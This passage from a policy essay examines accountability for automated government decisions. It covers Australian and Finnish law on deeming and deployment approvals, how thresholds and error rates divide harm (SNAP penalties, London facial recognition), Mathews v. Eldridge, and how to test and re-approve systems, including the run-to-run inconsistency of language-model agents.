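The government has continued to automate, and in November 2025 it made an assessment tool compulsory in aged care. Human assessors collect the information, but the software classifies how much support each person can get, and the assessors could not override it. iTnews reports 834 requests for internal review and complaints from people whom the tool put at a lower level of support even though their health had worsened. The Senate passed a bill to restore the assessors' judgement. By September the government had agreed to a fix, but only for "clearly incorrect" results, according to Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026).

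A government bill on disability support would go further than the older deeming provisions by letting computers make "evaluative determinations", which include exercising a discretion and forming a state of mind. The ATO won *Pintarich* because no officer had formed the necessary state of mind, but under this bill a program could supply one. Ed Santow, a former Human Rights Commissioner, wrote on LinkedIn that automated decisions under the bill would be harder to review.

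Chaney, an independent member of Parliament, introduced her own bill on 7 September 2026. It would require agencies to disclose where they automate, let humans override high-risk decisions and give people a right to fast review. According to *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), a page on the parliamentary tracking site OPAX, the bill would also generally prevent agencies from automating discretionary judgements. The government is unlikely to support the bill because it is working on its own safeguards.

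A narrower change takes effect on 10 December 2026, when privacy policies will have to disclose the use of personal information in automated decisions that significantly affect people, even where a person makes the final decision, according to HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes*. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer lists what a policy must cover: the kinds of personal information the programs use, the kinds of decisions they make alone, and the kinds they contribute to substantially and directly. The list does not include the name of a responsible official. The duty could still tell people a good deal, because when Australia's information commissioner checked the websites of 23 agencies with authority to automate decisions, only four disclosed that they did so.

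Australia and the United States also name officials for AI through internal policy. Under Australia's policy for the responsible use of AI in government, agencies designate accountable officials, and a December 2025 version adds an accountable owner for individual uses of AI within its scope. In the US, an April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office directs agencies to appoint a chief AI officer and to record who accepts the risk of each "high-impact" use. These officials have to answer questions inside government about a system, but the policies do not make the system's outputs the officials' own decisions in law.

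### Section 118 of Finland's constitution

In Finland, deeming raises a constitutional problem. Section 118 of the constitution makes each civil servant responsible for the lawfulness of their own official acts. An official who presents a matter to the decision-maker shares responsibility for the decision unless they object to it. Anyone who suffers a loss or a violation of rights through an official's unlawful act can ask for the official to be prosecuted and can seek damages from the official or the public body.

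People rarely use this last right. Its main value is probably preventive, because an official who could face a criminal charge has a reason to check the law before signing. When software decides alone, the public body can still owe damages, but a prosecutor has no official's act to examine.

In Bill 18/2019, the government proposed letting the Finnish Immigration Service automate some decisions and making its director general responsible for all of them. Ahonen and Erkkilä, in *Transparency in algorithmic decision-making*, describe how Parliament's Constitutional Law Committee, which checks bills against the constitution, dismissed the idea. The Committee regarded the director general's liability as an artificial construction because it was unconnected to anything she or he would do in making a particular decision. It wanted a real link between automated decisions and officials' liability.

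This objection has force in criminal law. If Finland had made the head of the housing agency personally liable for refusing the cleaner, a court could unjustly convict someone who had never heard of the cleaner or of the division by 52. More likely, the court would look for some fault of the agency head's own and find none, so the liability would have no effect. Australian deeming avoids this difficulty because it is meant to identify the decision-maker for legal review, and it doesn't threaten the secretary with punishment for each error.

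The government removed the articles on automation from the bill. According to an official whom Ahonen and Erkkilä interviewed, this left the Immigration Service unsure how to proceed, because it had planned and budgeted for more automation. The service had unsuccessfully offered to automate only decisions in the applicant's favour.

### The tax decisions of 2019

The Finnish Tax Administration was already using software to make decisions on a large scale. Its internal rules made a "process owner" responsible for planning, developing and monitoring each nationwide process. The agency expected that these officials could also be legally responsible for the individual decisions.

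In November 2019 Finland's Deputy Parliamentary Ombudsman, who oversees the legality of official conduct, rejected this in a group of decisions on automated taxation. She considered the internal rules too general to show who would be criminally liable, for what and to what extent. A process owner is closer to the software than a director general, but may not have written or checked the rule that produced a wrong tax bill.

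The Deputy Ombudsman also found that the agency lacked a sufficient legal basis for automated decisions and had failed to tell taxpayers when an algorithm had made a decision. The agency had argued that its automated decisions had no legal effects on taxpayers, but Ahonen and Erkkilä point out that its procedures could add surcharges to a tax bill. She joined the Constitutional Law Committee in calling for general legislation.

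### Suksi's argument about the choice to automate

The Finnish public law scholar Markku Suksi, who wrote before that legislation existed, traced the problem back to an agency's decision to automate. Acts of Parliament require officials to give people advice, ask for missing documents, pass a misdirected application to the right authority and stand aside if they have a conflict of interest. Many of these rules no longer have any practical effect on a type of decision once an agency hands it to software. Suksi therefore saw the agency's internal choice as almost legislative, because it in effect sets aside acts of Parliament.

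He does not think appeals make up for this. Only a small share of decisions reach a court, and judges need procedural rules to measure a decision against. If those rules no longer apply and nothing has replaced them, a court has less basis for assessing the decision.

One of his examples is a student known as R.L. In 2015 Kela's software calculated the length of his studies without allowing for his compulsory military service. Kela sent the result straight to the Tax Administration, where another automated system refused him a tax deduction. R.L. noticed years later, and Kela had difficulty finding out what had gone wrong. In May 2019 a civil servant signed a corrected decision, which did not mention the software's error.

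Agencies have always written staff manuals that shape thousands of decisions without becoming legislation, but a clerk who follows a manual can notice that a case is unusual, phone the applicant or ask a supervisor. Software departs from its instructions only where somebody planned for it. "Almost legislative" is a fair description of how widely the choice applies, but it is less accurate about the choice's legal force, since the agency cannot change who is entitled to a benefit and a court can still overturn its decisions.

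Suksi wanted an act of Parliament to authorise each use of automation, and a civil servant to be responsible for each system. He also wanted to bar machine learning from making administrative decisions, at least for now, because a model predicts from old cases while an official has to apply the law as it stands.

### Finland's 2023 legislation

The new rules took effect on 1 May 2023 and gave Finnish agencies a general power to automate, broader than the case-by-case authorisation Suksi had proposed. The Administrative Procedure Act determines which decisions software may make, and the Information Management Act governs how an agency puts the software into use.

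In Finland, software may decide a matter only if nothing in it needs case-by-case consideration, or if an official has already settled the parts that do. The software must follow processing rules that people wrote in advance on the basis of the law. This excludes learning AI from fully automated decisions, as Traficom, the Finnish transport and communications agency, tells its customers. Canada's directive sets the approver's rank by a system's likely effects, whereas the Finnish test depends on the kind of judgement a decision requires.

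The test is looser than it sounds, because an agency can automate a judgement once it has made that judgement often enough. The government's explanation of the law describes two kinds of suitable case. In one, the answer follows clearly from the statute and the facts. In the other, the statute leaves a lot of room for interpretation, but the agency has a settled practice of deciding cases with certain features in the same way. Somebody still has to use discretion to decide that the practice is settled.

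Before launch, the agency must document the processing rules, test the software against them, plan how to monitor quality and correct errors, and appoint people to do this work. It then adopts and publishes the deployment decision. In each automated decision, the agency must tell the recipient that software made the decision and where to find the deployment decision.

A person must also be able to ask for the decision to be corrected free of charge, and an official must handle the request. This condition does not apply when the software grants what the person asked for. Under a separate law for tax and customs, software may decide some requests for correction, but people must still be able to reach a human.

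### The KEHA Centre's decision of 14 October 2024

The KEHA Centre is a state agency that supports Finland's employment services. Its deployment decision of 14 October 2024 lets software issue "employment statements" at the start and end of a person's job search. Kela or an unemployment fund relies on the statement when deciding whether to pay unemployment benefit.

The document is a few pages long and mostly explains how the procedure meets each legal requirement. KEHA states that its software uses only fixed rules. Some come straight from legislation, and others reflect established practice. The software passes a case to an official if, for example, what the jobseeker declared conflicts with other information. If KEHA gives a jobseeker the chance to comment before the decision and she does, an official also reads her statement. A similar rule might have let the cleaner explain that her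 earnings were seasonal.

The decision is based on three sets of documents: the processing rules, the quality assurance documents, and the documents for quality control and error handling. The decision lists these documents but does not reproduce them, so a reader can learn from it who approved the procedure but cannot use it alone to check a particular rule. KEHA publishes some more information on the same website.

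Matias Vainio, a head of unit, presented the matter, and Jaakko Westerlund, a director of department, approved it. Section 118 attaches responsibility to both roles. KEHA says it has also appointed people to take charge of quality assurance, quality control and errors, but does not name them here. The deployment decision is thus an ordinary official act, and the constitution's rules on liability can apply to it without a legal fiction.

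Two retention periods help anyone who later wants to trace an error. For at least five years after a case closes, KEHA must be able to show which rules decided it and at which stages an official took part. It must also keep the deployment decision for at least five years from the start of the year after it stops using the procedure. If KEHA stopped in March 2027, it would have to keep the decision until at least the end of 2032.

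Nobody can appeal against the decision to deploy the software, so a jobseeker has no direct way to challenge it. She cannot appeal against an employment statement either, but she can ask the employment authority to reconsider it. Otherwise she has to wait for the benefit decision and, if she disagrees with it, ask the payer for a version she can appeal against. She can then appeal to the Unemployment Security Appeals Board and after that to the Insurance Court, which could correct her benefit.

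### Personal answerability for a smaller act

If a Finnish agency had adopted the division by 52 under these rules, the records would show which rule led to the cleaner's refusal, and probably who wrote it, who checked it against the statute and who approved the procedure. An investigator could ask each of these people what they knew. A deeming provision would give the cleaner much less, and it would blame a director for something he did not do.

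But those officials would answer for a narrower act than the refusal. The approving official can truthfully say that the file contained a legal analysis and successful tests, and that he had no reason to doubt either. The author of the rule can say that a lawyer reviewed it. The tester checked the software against the rule, and it divided by 52 as instructed. Finnish law holds officials accountable individually and does not recognise joint responsibility, so when several careful people each help to cause an error, it may be that none of them has committed an offence.

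The loss is smaller than it appears, because a human clerk who misread the statute in good faith would probably not be punished either. But the clerk could explain why she refused this particular claim. Under the Finnish system, nobody considers the claim until the cleaner complains. The official who then reviews it can correct the result but had no part in the refusal.

So the 2023 legislation moves personal answerability to an earlier and smaller act. That still seems better than attaching it to every output, because the signatories did examine and approve something. The arrangement works only if someone notices when a rule is wrong, and the law relies heavily on the people it affects to do so. In the University of Helsinki's *Digital administration turns citizens into quality controllers*, Terhi Esko and Riikka Koulu warn that people who don't understand how software reached a decision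 may not know when to complain. They also found the citizen's perspective conspicuously absent from the statements organisations submitted while the law was being prepared.

Official oversight before launch is also limited. Finland's information management board can review an agency's documentation, but it is not a court and has few powers to compel changes. Early drafts of the law would have let it oversee the decision to start using a system, but Parliament's final version left this out.

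Finland could strengthen the link by making agencies publish the processing rules with each deployment decision and letting affected groups challenge them before launch. A hotel workers' union would probably spot a rule that averages seasonal wages over 52 weeks. Objections would delay some useful systems, and people intent on fraud might learn from the rules. The fraud risk is small for a rule that only restates an income test in the statute.

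## Accepting a known error rate as a policy choice

An official who approves a system also accepts the mistakes it will make. If the housing agency's software is wrong on 1% of the 10 million claims it decides each year, 100,000 claimants get a wrong decision. This happens whether the deputy director read that number in the file or only a line saying that the system performed well in tests.

The deputy director cannot avoid accepting some errors by insisting on a perfect system. A trial run of 1,000 old claims with no mistakes is still compatible with an error rate of about 0.3%, or 30,000 claims a year. Having reviewers sign off on each claim doesn't avoid this either, because an agency that gives them 15 minutes per claim accepts the errors they would have found in an hour. Nobody signs for those errors, but approving a system gives one person an occasion to record the error rate being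 accepted.

### How a threshold divides the errors

An overall error rate does not show who bears the errors. In a system that scores people, this depends largely on the threshold, the score above which the system flags someone.

Suppose the agency's fraud model gives each claimant a probability of fraud, p. If the agency flags the claimant, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP, where C_FP is the cost of a false positive. If it leaves the claimant alone, the expected cost is p × C_FN, where C_FN is the cost of a false negative. Flagging is the cheaper choice when

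p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the agency should flag only people who are more likely than not to be committing fraud. If missing a fraud is nine times as bad as flagging an honest person, the threshold falls to 10%. Conversely, anyone who sets the threshold at 10% is treating a missed fraud as nine times as bad as a wrong flag, even if they have never thought about it.

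The harm from a wrong flag depends on what the agency does next. A letter asking for a recent payslip takes ten minutes to answer, but a suspended payment can make someone lose her flat. If the agency starts with letters and later moves to suspensions, it should raise the threshold for flagging, even though the software has not changed.

Suppose the agency runs the model on 1,000,000 claimants, of whom 1% (10,000) are committing fraud. At a loose threshold, the model detects 90% of the fraud and flags 5% of honest claimants. At a stricter threshold, it detects 60% of the fraud and flags 0.5% of honest claimants.

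| | Loose threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claimants flagged | 9,000 | 6,000 |
| Fraudulent claimants missed | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Honest claimants flagged | 49,500 | 4,950 |
| Share of flags that are right | 15% | 55% |

At the loose threshold, the model catches 90% of fraud and clears 95% of honest claimants, but 85% of the people it flags are honest, because honest claimants outnumber fraudulent ones by 99 to 1. The loose threshold catches 3,000 more frauds than the strict one and flags 44,550 more honest people. An agency that prefers the loose threshold is treating a missed fraud as at least about 15 times as bad as a wrong flag.

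### Who sets the costs

The agency loses money when it misses a fraud, while a wrong flag mostly harms the claimant, who loses time, worries and may be unable to pay rent. The agency therefore has a reason to underestimate C_FP, the cost of a wrong flag, even if everyone involved means well.

The agency may never estimate either cost. If its investigators can handle 11,000 cases a year, the threshold will probably end up near the strict one, because they can't work through more flags than that. If the agency then hires more investigators, it will lower the threshold, even though nobody has decided that honest claimants' time is worth less than before.

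At the housing agency, an analyst picks the threshold and the deputy director signs a file that reports 90% detection. The deputy director has unknowingly approved flagging 15 honest people for each extra fraud caught. One sentence in the file would fix this: "At this setting we expect to flag 49,500 honest claimants to catch 9,000 frauds." The formula can't be used to judge whether that trade-off is right. It averages over claimants, so a suspension counts the same for someone with savings as for someone without, and it works only if the model's probabilities are accurate.

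### Payment errors in US food assistance

Federal law sets an error tolerance for the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps poorer American households buy food. States decide who gets the benefit, and the federal government has so far paid for all of it. Section 10105 of *Public Law 119–21*, the July 2025 budget law, requires a state to pay part of the cost if its payment error rate is 6% or more.

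Staff calculate this rate by rechecking a sample of households, adding up the overpayments and underpayments, and dividing by the benefits paid, so it measures the share of money in error, not how many decisions were wrong. Bauer and Schanzenbach (2026) explain in *The SNAP state cost-shift policy leaves the program's existence to chance* that in fiscal year 2026, staff ignored errors of $58 a month or less if the household was eligible. The number of states in each band comes from *New Data Underscore SNAP Cost Shift's Harm to Low-Income Families*, by Bergh and Rosenbaum (2026) of the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (CBPP), a research institute that campaigns against the law.

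| State's payment error rate | Share of benefits the state pays | States in this band, fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 6% | 0% | 9 |
| 6% to under 8% | 5% | 6 |
| 8% to under 10% | 10% | 16 |
| 10% or more | 15% | 19 |

The US Department of Agriculture (USDA, 2026) reported a national payment error rate of 10.62% for fiscal 2025, or $10.1 billion, mostly in overpayments.

Under current law, states start paying in fiscal 2028, which begins on 1 October 2027. For that year a state may use its error rate from 2025 or 2026, and in later years it must use the rate from three years earlier. States with rates at or above about 13.33% in 2025 get a delay until fiscal 2029, and those above it in 2026 until fiscal 2030. One odd result is that New Jersey, which cut its rate from 14.33% to 6.86% in a year, could owe about $100 million, while Illinois, at 14.67%, would owe nothing at first. On 6 December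 2026, leaders of the agriculture committees in both houses of Congress unveiled a farm bill that would postpone the payments to fiscal 2030, as Higham (2026) reports in *Republicans Make Major SNAP Benefit Concession in Farm Bill Deal*. Congress has not passed it.

The bands are also too narrow for the precision of the measurement. Bauer and Schanzenbach calculate that a state's typical 95% confidence interval spans 4.4 percentage points, more than twice the width of the middle bands, so chance variation in the sample can change what a state owes.

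### Wrongful refusals that the target leaves out

The payment error rate covers only households that receive SNAP. If a state wrongly refuses a family, the family does not appear in it.

The federal government separately measures errors in refusing, terminating and suspending SNAP benefits. According to the USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates*, 44.5% of these actions in fiscal 2023 involved some error. Many of the errors were procedural, such as an unclear notice, but in 17% the decision itself was wrong. Bergh and Rosenbaum point out that states face no comparable penalty for these errors.

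A state can do well on payment errors and badly on errors in refusals and terminations, or the reverse. Kentucky's payment error rate was 4.70% in fiscal 2025, so it would pay nothing. But 41% of its refusals and terminations had some error the year before, according to the USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Case and Procedural Error Rates (CAPER) Fiscal Year 2024*. Massachusetts had a lower rate on that measure, 21%, but its payment error rate of 12.49% could cost it about $350 million.

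*Paying for Payment Errors*, by Corinth (2026), an economist at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), shows that the law only partly rewards states for refusing people, as critics often say it does. Adding a household lowers the state's error rate if the household's expected error, as a share of its benefit, is below the state's current rate. Suppose the cleaner lived in a state with a rate of 10% and was due $200 a month. Because her income varies, there is a one in four chance that the state would get her benefit wrong by $120. Her expected error is $30, or 15% of her benefit, so the state's rate would be lower without her. A retired neighbour on a fixed pension would lower the rate, so the state has a reason to keep him. The formula therefore works against eligible people whose circumstances are hard to verify.

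It also favours small overpayments. An extra $50 a month is within the tolerance, so it doesn't count as an error, but it lowers the state's error rate by increasing the total that errors are divided by.

Nobody has shown how far states have acted on these incentives. CBPP's *Congress Must Delay SNAP Cost Shift to Stanch SNAP Participation Losses* (2026) reports that about 5.5 million people lost SNAP in the year after the law passed. CBPP considers the cost shift the most likely reason the fall exceeded official forecasts. Corinth compared states with stronger and weaker incentives to cut their error rates and found no link between the strength of the incentive and the size of the fall in caseloads. He acknowledges that his method would miss a response shared by all states. CBPP's inference is weaker still, because the same law expanded work requirements and the forecasts could have been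 wrong.

AEI's *SNAP's New Cost Share Requirement Is a Blunt but Necessary Tool* defends the policy partly on the grounds that the three-year lag gives states time to find the money and a yearly chance to lower their error rates. That is a reasonable defence of making states pay for errors, but it does not explain why they should pay nothing for wrongful refusals. Congress could count wrongly refused benefits in the same error rate.

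### Facial recognition thresholds in Britain

Police in London use live facial recognition, in which cameras scan passers-by and software compares each face with photographs on a watchlist. If the similarity score exceeds a threshold, the software alerts officers, who decide whether to stop the person. The score is not a probability, so the formula above does not give the right threshold directly, but with a higher threshold, police still stop fewer innocent people and miss more wanted people.

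The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) gives the threshold for each deployment. On 6 January, for example, officers in Ilford used a threshold of 0.64 and a watchlist of 16,843 people. The system scanned an estimated 18,285 faces and produced 12 alerts, all correct, which led to seven arrests.

The force's error rate differs greatly depending on whether it is a share of faces or of alerts. BBC News' *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports a false alert rate of 0.0003% of more than three million faces. SE Londoner reports the rate as a share of alerts, at 0.56% in 2025, down from 87.5% in 2020. The force's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) credits the technology with 962 arrests in the year to September 2025.

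The share of facial recognition alerts that are correct depends partly on how many wanted people walk past the cameras. Big Brother Watch, which campaigns against the technology, describes a trial at London railway stations in *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). By June 2026, the British Transport Police had scanned over 330,000 faces, with one false alert and no correct ones. The false alert rate was about 0.0003% per face, the same as the Metropolitan Police's, yet the only alert was wrong. Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, reports that the trial later passed 500,000 faces and cost £320,000, with one false match and no arrests directly from the technology. Few wanted people may have used those stations, or the cameras may have missed them.

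Neither police force's figures are enough to settle that kind of question, because they leave out wanted people who walk past without triggering an alert. Outsiders can see that the Metropolitan Police chose a threshold of 0.64 and can count the people it wrongly flagged, but they can't tell how many more wanted people it would find at 0.60.

The harm from a false alert also depends on how officers respond. Officers held Shaun Thompson for 30 minutes after a false match, demanded his fingerprints and threatened him with arrest, although he showed them several identity documents. If they had accepted the documents, the same software error would have delayed him for a minute or two.

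### The argument for stating the rate

The argument for accepting errors openly starts from the fact that people make mistakes too. State staff play a large part in the SNAP programs, where 17% of refusals and terminations were wrong. If the housing agency rejects software with a 1% error rate, it still has to decide the claims, and its clerks may make more errors. But human error supports using the software only if someone has compared the software and the clerks on the same claims.

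The next premise is that an agency can measure its error rate by rechecking a sample of claims. A recheck misses mistakes in the instructions themselves, like Michigan's, so the measured rate is often a minimum.

The last premise is that people can argue about an error rate once somebody states it, and SNAP is good evidence for this. Congress chose 6%, economists found faults in the formula, states complained about the cost, and the two parties are now bargaining over the start date. They could not have had that argument about a tolerance that existed only in a programmer's settings. But officials have an obvious reason to avoid stating a rate, because "Agency plans 100,000 wrong decisions" is a bad headline even if the old procedure made 300,000.

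If the premises hold, the approving official should state the expected number of errors, say who is likely to suffer them, and accept responsibility for them in writing. The premises don't show that a 1% error rate is acceptable. To judge that, the official also needs to know what lowering the rate would require.

### *Mathews v. Eldridge* and mass justice

The US Supreme Court made this comparison part of constitutional law in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). Officials had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits based on a questionnaire and medical reports. He argued that they owed him a hearing first, as *Goldberg v. Kelly* had required for welfare payments. The Court disagreed because he could have a hearing afterwards and collect back pay if he won.

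To decide what procedure the government owes someone, the Court weighs three things: how much the person stands to lose, how likely the current procedure is to produce an error and how much an extra safeguard would help, and what the safeguard would cost the government. Justice Lewis Powell wrote that the Court should consider the risk of error in "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions". The Constitution therefore tolerates some wrong decisions if preventing them would cost too much.

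The housing agency could use the test to decide whether to require a phone call before each refusal. At 15 minutes each, 2 million calls would cost about €19 million a year. If the calls prevented 20,000 wrong refusals, the agency would spend about €940 on each one prevented, probably less than losing her flat would cost a claimant. The Court also distinguished *Goldberg* because disability benefits, unlike welfare, do not depend on financial need. Housing benefit does, so the cleaner's case is closer to *Goldberg*.

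The case also shows how hard the second factor is to measure. The parties' figures for how often officials' decisions were reversed ranged from 3.3% of all decisions to 58.6% of those that claimants had appealed after a first reconsideration. Back pay can also come too late. Justice William Brennan noted in his dissent that the Eldridges had lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession.

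The American legal scholar Jerry Mashaw developed the idea that error is a matter for management. In *The Management Side of Due Process* (1974), he argued that appeals and hearings do little to make a large benefits program accurate, because most claimants never use them, and that agencies should monitor the quality of decisions across the whole caseload. His book *Bureaucratic Justice* (1983), a study of the federal disability program, describes an ideal he calls bureaucratic rationality, in which an agency tries to minimise the combined cost of wrong decisions and running the program. Mashaw thought this could be a form of justice, and his account is probably the best defence of system approval.

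Mashaw thought other things mattered besides accuracy at a reasonable cost. *Bureaucratic Justice* describes two other ideals, a professional who tries to help the client and a judge who hears the parties and decides what each deserves. In a 1976 article on *Mathews*, he criticised the Court for valuing procedure almost entirely by the errors it prevents. People also care whether anyone listened to them and explained the outcome. Software with a very low error rate could still fail them in that respect.

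### Objections to accepting errors

The statute gives housing benefit to everyone who meets its conditions, so the agency has violated the legal right of each of the 100,000 people, however accurate it is on average. A defender can reply that accepting an error rate is a decision about how much to spend on checking and leaves each person's entitlement unchanged. That reply holds only if the agency corrects every error it finds. An official cannot justify the cleaner's refusal by saying that it falls within the agreed tolerance.

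Errors also tend to fall on particular groups. Suppose 200,000 of the agency's 10 million claims come from seasonal workers, and averaging causes 50,000 wrong refusals among them. Their error rate is 25% and everyone else's is about 0.5%, but the overall rate is still 1%. The cleaner will probably be refused again next winter for the same reason. This weakens the argument from public debate, because a majority can easily agree to an overall error rate that is higher than its own. An approving official should at least see the rate for each group that the agency can identify.

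The Metropolitan Police's false alerts raise the same worry. Eight of the ten involved Black people, according to BBC News, and the force says the imbalance is not statistically significant. Whether that is right depends on the racial make-up of the watchlist and of the people the cameras scanned. If half of the people scanned were Black and the software was equally likely to misidentify anyone, eight or more out of ten would happen by chance about 5% of the time. If a fifth were Black, the chance would be less than 1 in 10,000. Ten cases are too few to prove much, but they don't show that the system is fair.

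Appeals, another common defence of a known error rate, mainly help the people who appeal. An agency that relies on them to catch mistakes should count the errors that nobody contests as part of the rate it accepts. When a tribunal finds that the cleaner's income was wrongly averaged, the agency can also search its records for everyone it refused under the same rule and reopen those claims. Software makes this much easier than it was with paper files, provided the agency has recorded which rule decided each claim.

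### Unknown mistakes and unlawful rules

An official who accepts a 1% error rate does not know which claims will go wrong, and can prevent the errors only by paying for more checks or giving up the system. A rule that the official knows to be unlawful is different. Once the deputy director learns that the law requires current earnings, each further refusal based on the yearly average is a choice. That is true even though the 50,000 refusals fit within a tolerance of 100,000 and the overall error rate is lower than it was under the clerks. Stopping the rule may be expensive, but the expense gives the agency no power to keep breaking the law. Robodebt can't be defended as a system with a high error rate, because its method of calculating debts was unlawful.

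Whether a fraud model's error rate is tolerable can depend on what happens to the people it flags. At the loose threshold, the housing agency knows that 85% of the people it flags are honest, but not which ones. If a flag only leads to a request for a payslip, the agency has not yet decided anything about the person. If a flag stops payments, the agency is knowingly withholding money from tens of thousands of people, most of whom are entitled to it. Unless the statute allows suspension on suspicion alone, that looks much more like an unlawful rule than a tolerable error rate.

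Officials may also only suspect an error. A lawyer might warn that the yearly average is probably wrong, while the department waits for a second opinion or a court ruling. Meanwhile, the agency can stop the software from refusing seasonal workers and send their claims to case reviewers who look at current earnings. Reviewing 200,000 claims a year at 15 minutes each would take about 31 reviewers.

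## Testing before approval and renewal of approval afterwards

An approving official can accept an expected number of errors only if someone has estimated it. To estimate it, the agency can run the software on old claims, run it beside the staff who still make the decisions, or let it decide a small share of real claims. Each method misses some kinds of error. The results apply only to the version the agency tested and the law in force at the time.

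### Tests on past claims

The cheapest way to test the software is to run it on claims the agency has already decided and compare the results. This harms nobody, but it treats the old decisions as correct. If the housing agency's clerks had always averaged income over the year, the software, which divides annual income by 52, would match their decisions every time. The agency therefore needs a blind recheck of the test claims against the statute, and that work limits how many claims it can use.

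A test's result also depends on which claims it uses. In July the cleaner earns well over €250 a week, so refusing her would be correct. A test that used only summer claims would include few people like her.

### How many claims a test needs

Suppose the software is wrong on a share p of all claims. The chance that n randomly chosen claims contain no error is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

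p ≈ 3/n

If n sampled claims contain no error, the official can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3/n. The table applies this to the housing agency's 10 million claims a year, assuming staff need an hour to recheck each claim.

| Claims tested, all correct | Error rate could still be up to | Wrong decisions a year at that rate | Reviewers needed for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
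| 300 | 1% | 100,000 | 0.2 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 | 2 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 | 19 |

A single error in the 300 claims raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%. The programmers will probably fix the fault, run the same 300 claims again and get a perfect score. That score doesn't bring the limit back to 1%, because they used those claims to correct the software. They need to test the corrected software on 300 new claims.

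A small sample can also miss a serious fault. The averaging causes 50,000 wrong refusals a year, or 0.5% of all claims, and a random sample of 300 claims has a 22% chance of including none of these refusals.

An overall error rate can also hide high error rates in groups other than seasonal workers. Suppose self-employed people make 2% of the claims, and the software is wrong on 20% of theirs. They add 0.4 percentage points to the overall rate (0.02 × 0.20). If the software is wrong on 0.5% of the other claims, the overall rate is 0.89%, and the agency can truthfully write "below 1%" in the approval file. A random sample of 300 claims would contain about six from self-employed people, and there is a 26% chance that the software would get all six right. To show that the group's error rate is below 1%, the agency needs 300 correct results from that group. It could sample the group directly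 or test about 15,000 random claims. Sampling directly requires far fewer tests, but someone first has to suspect that the group is different.

### Parallel running and staged release

In parallel running, the software processes new claims while staff decide them as before, without seeing its results. The test uses current claimants and current law, and the software's mistakes affect nobody.

When the staff and the software disagree, a third person has to decide which is right. If the software is wrong on 1% of 10,000 claims, the staff are wrong on 3%, and they never make a mistake on the same claim, they will disagree on 400 claims. Counting every disagreement against the software would give it an error rate of 4% rather than 1%. Agreement can also mislead, since staff and software may follow the same faulty instruction. And because the staff can't see the software's proposals, the trial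 doesn't show how they would behave as case reviewers.

In a staged release, the software decides a small share of real claims, and the agency increases the share if the results are good. This is the only one of the three methods that shows how claimants respond to the decisions, including whether they understand the letters and appeal. But the software's mistakes affect real people, so approval has to come before the release begins.

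If a tribunal takes six months to decide an appeal, and the agency starts by using the software for 1% of claims and doubles that share every month, the software will be deciding 64% of claims when the first rulings arrive. The agency should choose the early claims at random, because starting with the simplest ones would make the software look better than it is.

### Changes in the claimants and the law

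A good test result can become outdated without any change to the software. If a recession doubles the self-employed share of claims from 2% to 4%, the overall error rate in the example rises from 0.89% to 1.28%.

A change in the law can do more damage if an automated system keeps applying the old rules. Under Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, which began in 2018, the government can suspend, reduce or cancel income support when people repeatedly miss compulsory activities such as job interviews. A 2022 change in the law gave officials more discretion over whether to cut off a payment. According to iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system*, nobody updated the "predominantly automated" system to reflect this for more than two years.

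The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) describes the problem in its subtitle, "when the law is changed but the system isn't". Austaxpolicy's *Commonwealth Ombudsman finds cancellation of income support payments under Target Compliance Framework* reports that the investigation found the cancellations unlawful. Information Age's *Not lawful govt system cancelled 1,009 job seekers benefits* reports that about 1,000 people were affected. A test in 2018 could not have found this fault, because the discretion did not exist yet.

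The total number of unlawful cancellations may be far higher. TrendsWhat's *Centrelink's 300,000-Cancellation Problem Is Bigger Than a Glitch* cites a Guardian Australia report that officials told a Senate hearing in June 2026 of roughly 300,000 such cancellations. Those arose instead because people had too little time to get back in touch with a job provider after missing an activity.

### Repeated runs that differ

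Fixed-rule software gives the same result every time it processes the same facts, but a language model may not. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions formed 136 groups of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. The researchers also estimated how often a model would answer all four variants correctly four times each, which takes 16 correct answers in a row. On this measure, the same five models averaged 86%.

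If each answer had an independent 3% chance of being wrong, a model would get all 16 right only about 61% of the time. The models did better because their failures were concentrated in certain questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong on every run, and the other half from questions it got wrong on only some runs. A test that asks each question once can easily miss the second kind of failure.

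Running each test claim once gives a fair estimate of the share of decisions that are wrong, but it overstates reliability when the agency needs the right result for the same person many times. If an agent rechecks every claimant weekly and has a 0.1% chance each week of wrongly stopping the payment, about 5% of claimants would wrongly lose a payment at least once in a year. Inconsistency is also unfair in itself, because two people with identical facts can get different decisions. An approving official should therefore ask for several runs of each test claim and a count of how often the result changed.

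The 86% figure does not predict performance on benefit claims, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model had failed, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images. That weakness would matter for an agent that reads photographs of payslips. Individual human testers also made mistakes, answering about 91% of the original questions correctly.

### What an approval covers after the system changes

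An official approves a particular version of a system. For fixed-rule software, the version consists of a numbered set of rules and a list of the databases the software uses. For an agent, it also includes the version of the language model, its instructions, its tools and its settings. When Kelly and colleagues reduced the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its consistency score on mathematical and rule-following questions fell from 97.5% to 55.1%. An agency could lower the reasoning effort to save money and still truthfully say that it uses the model the official approved.

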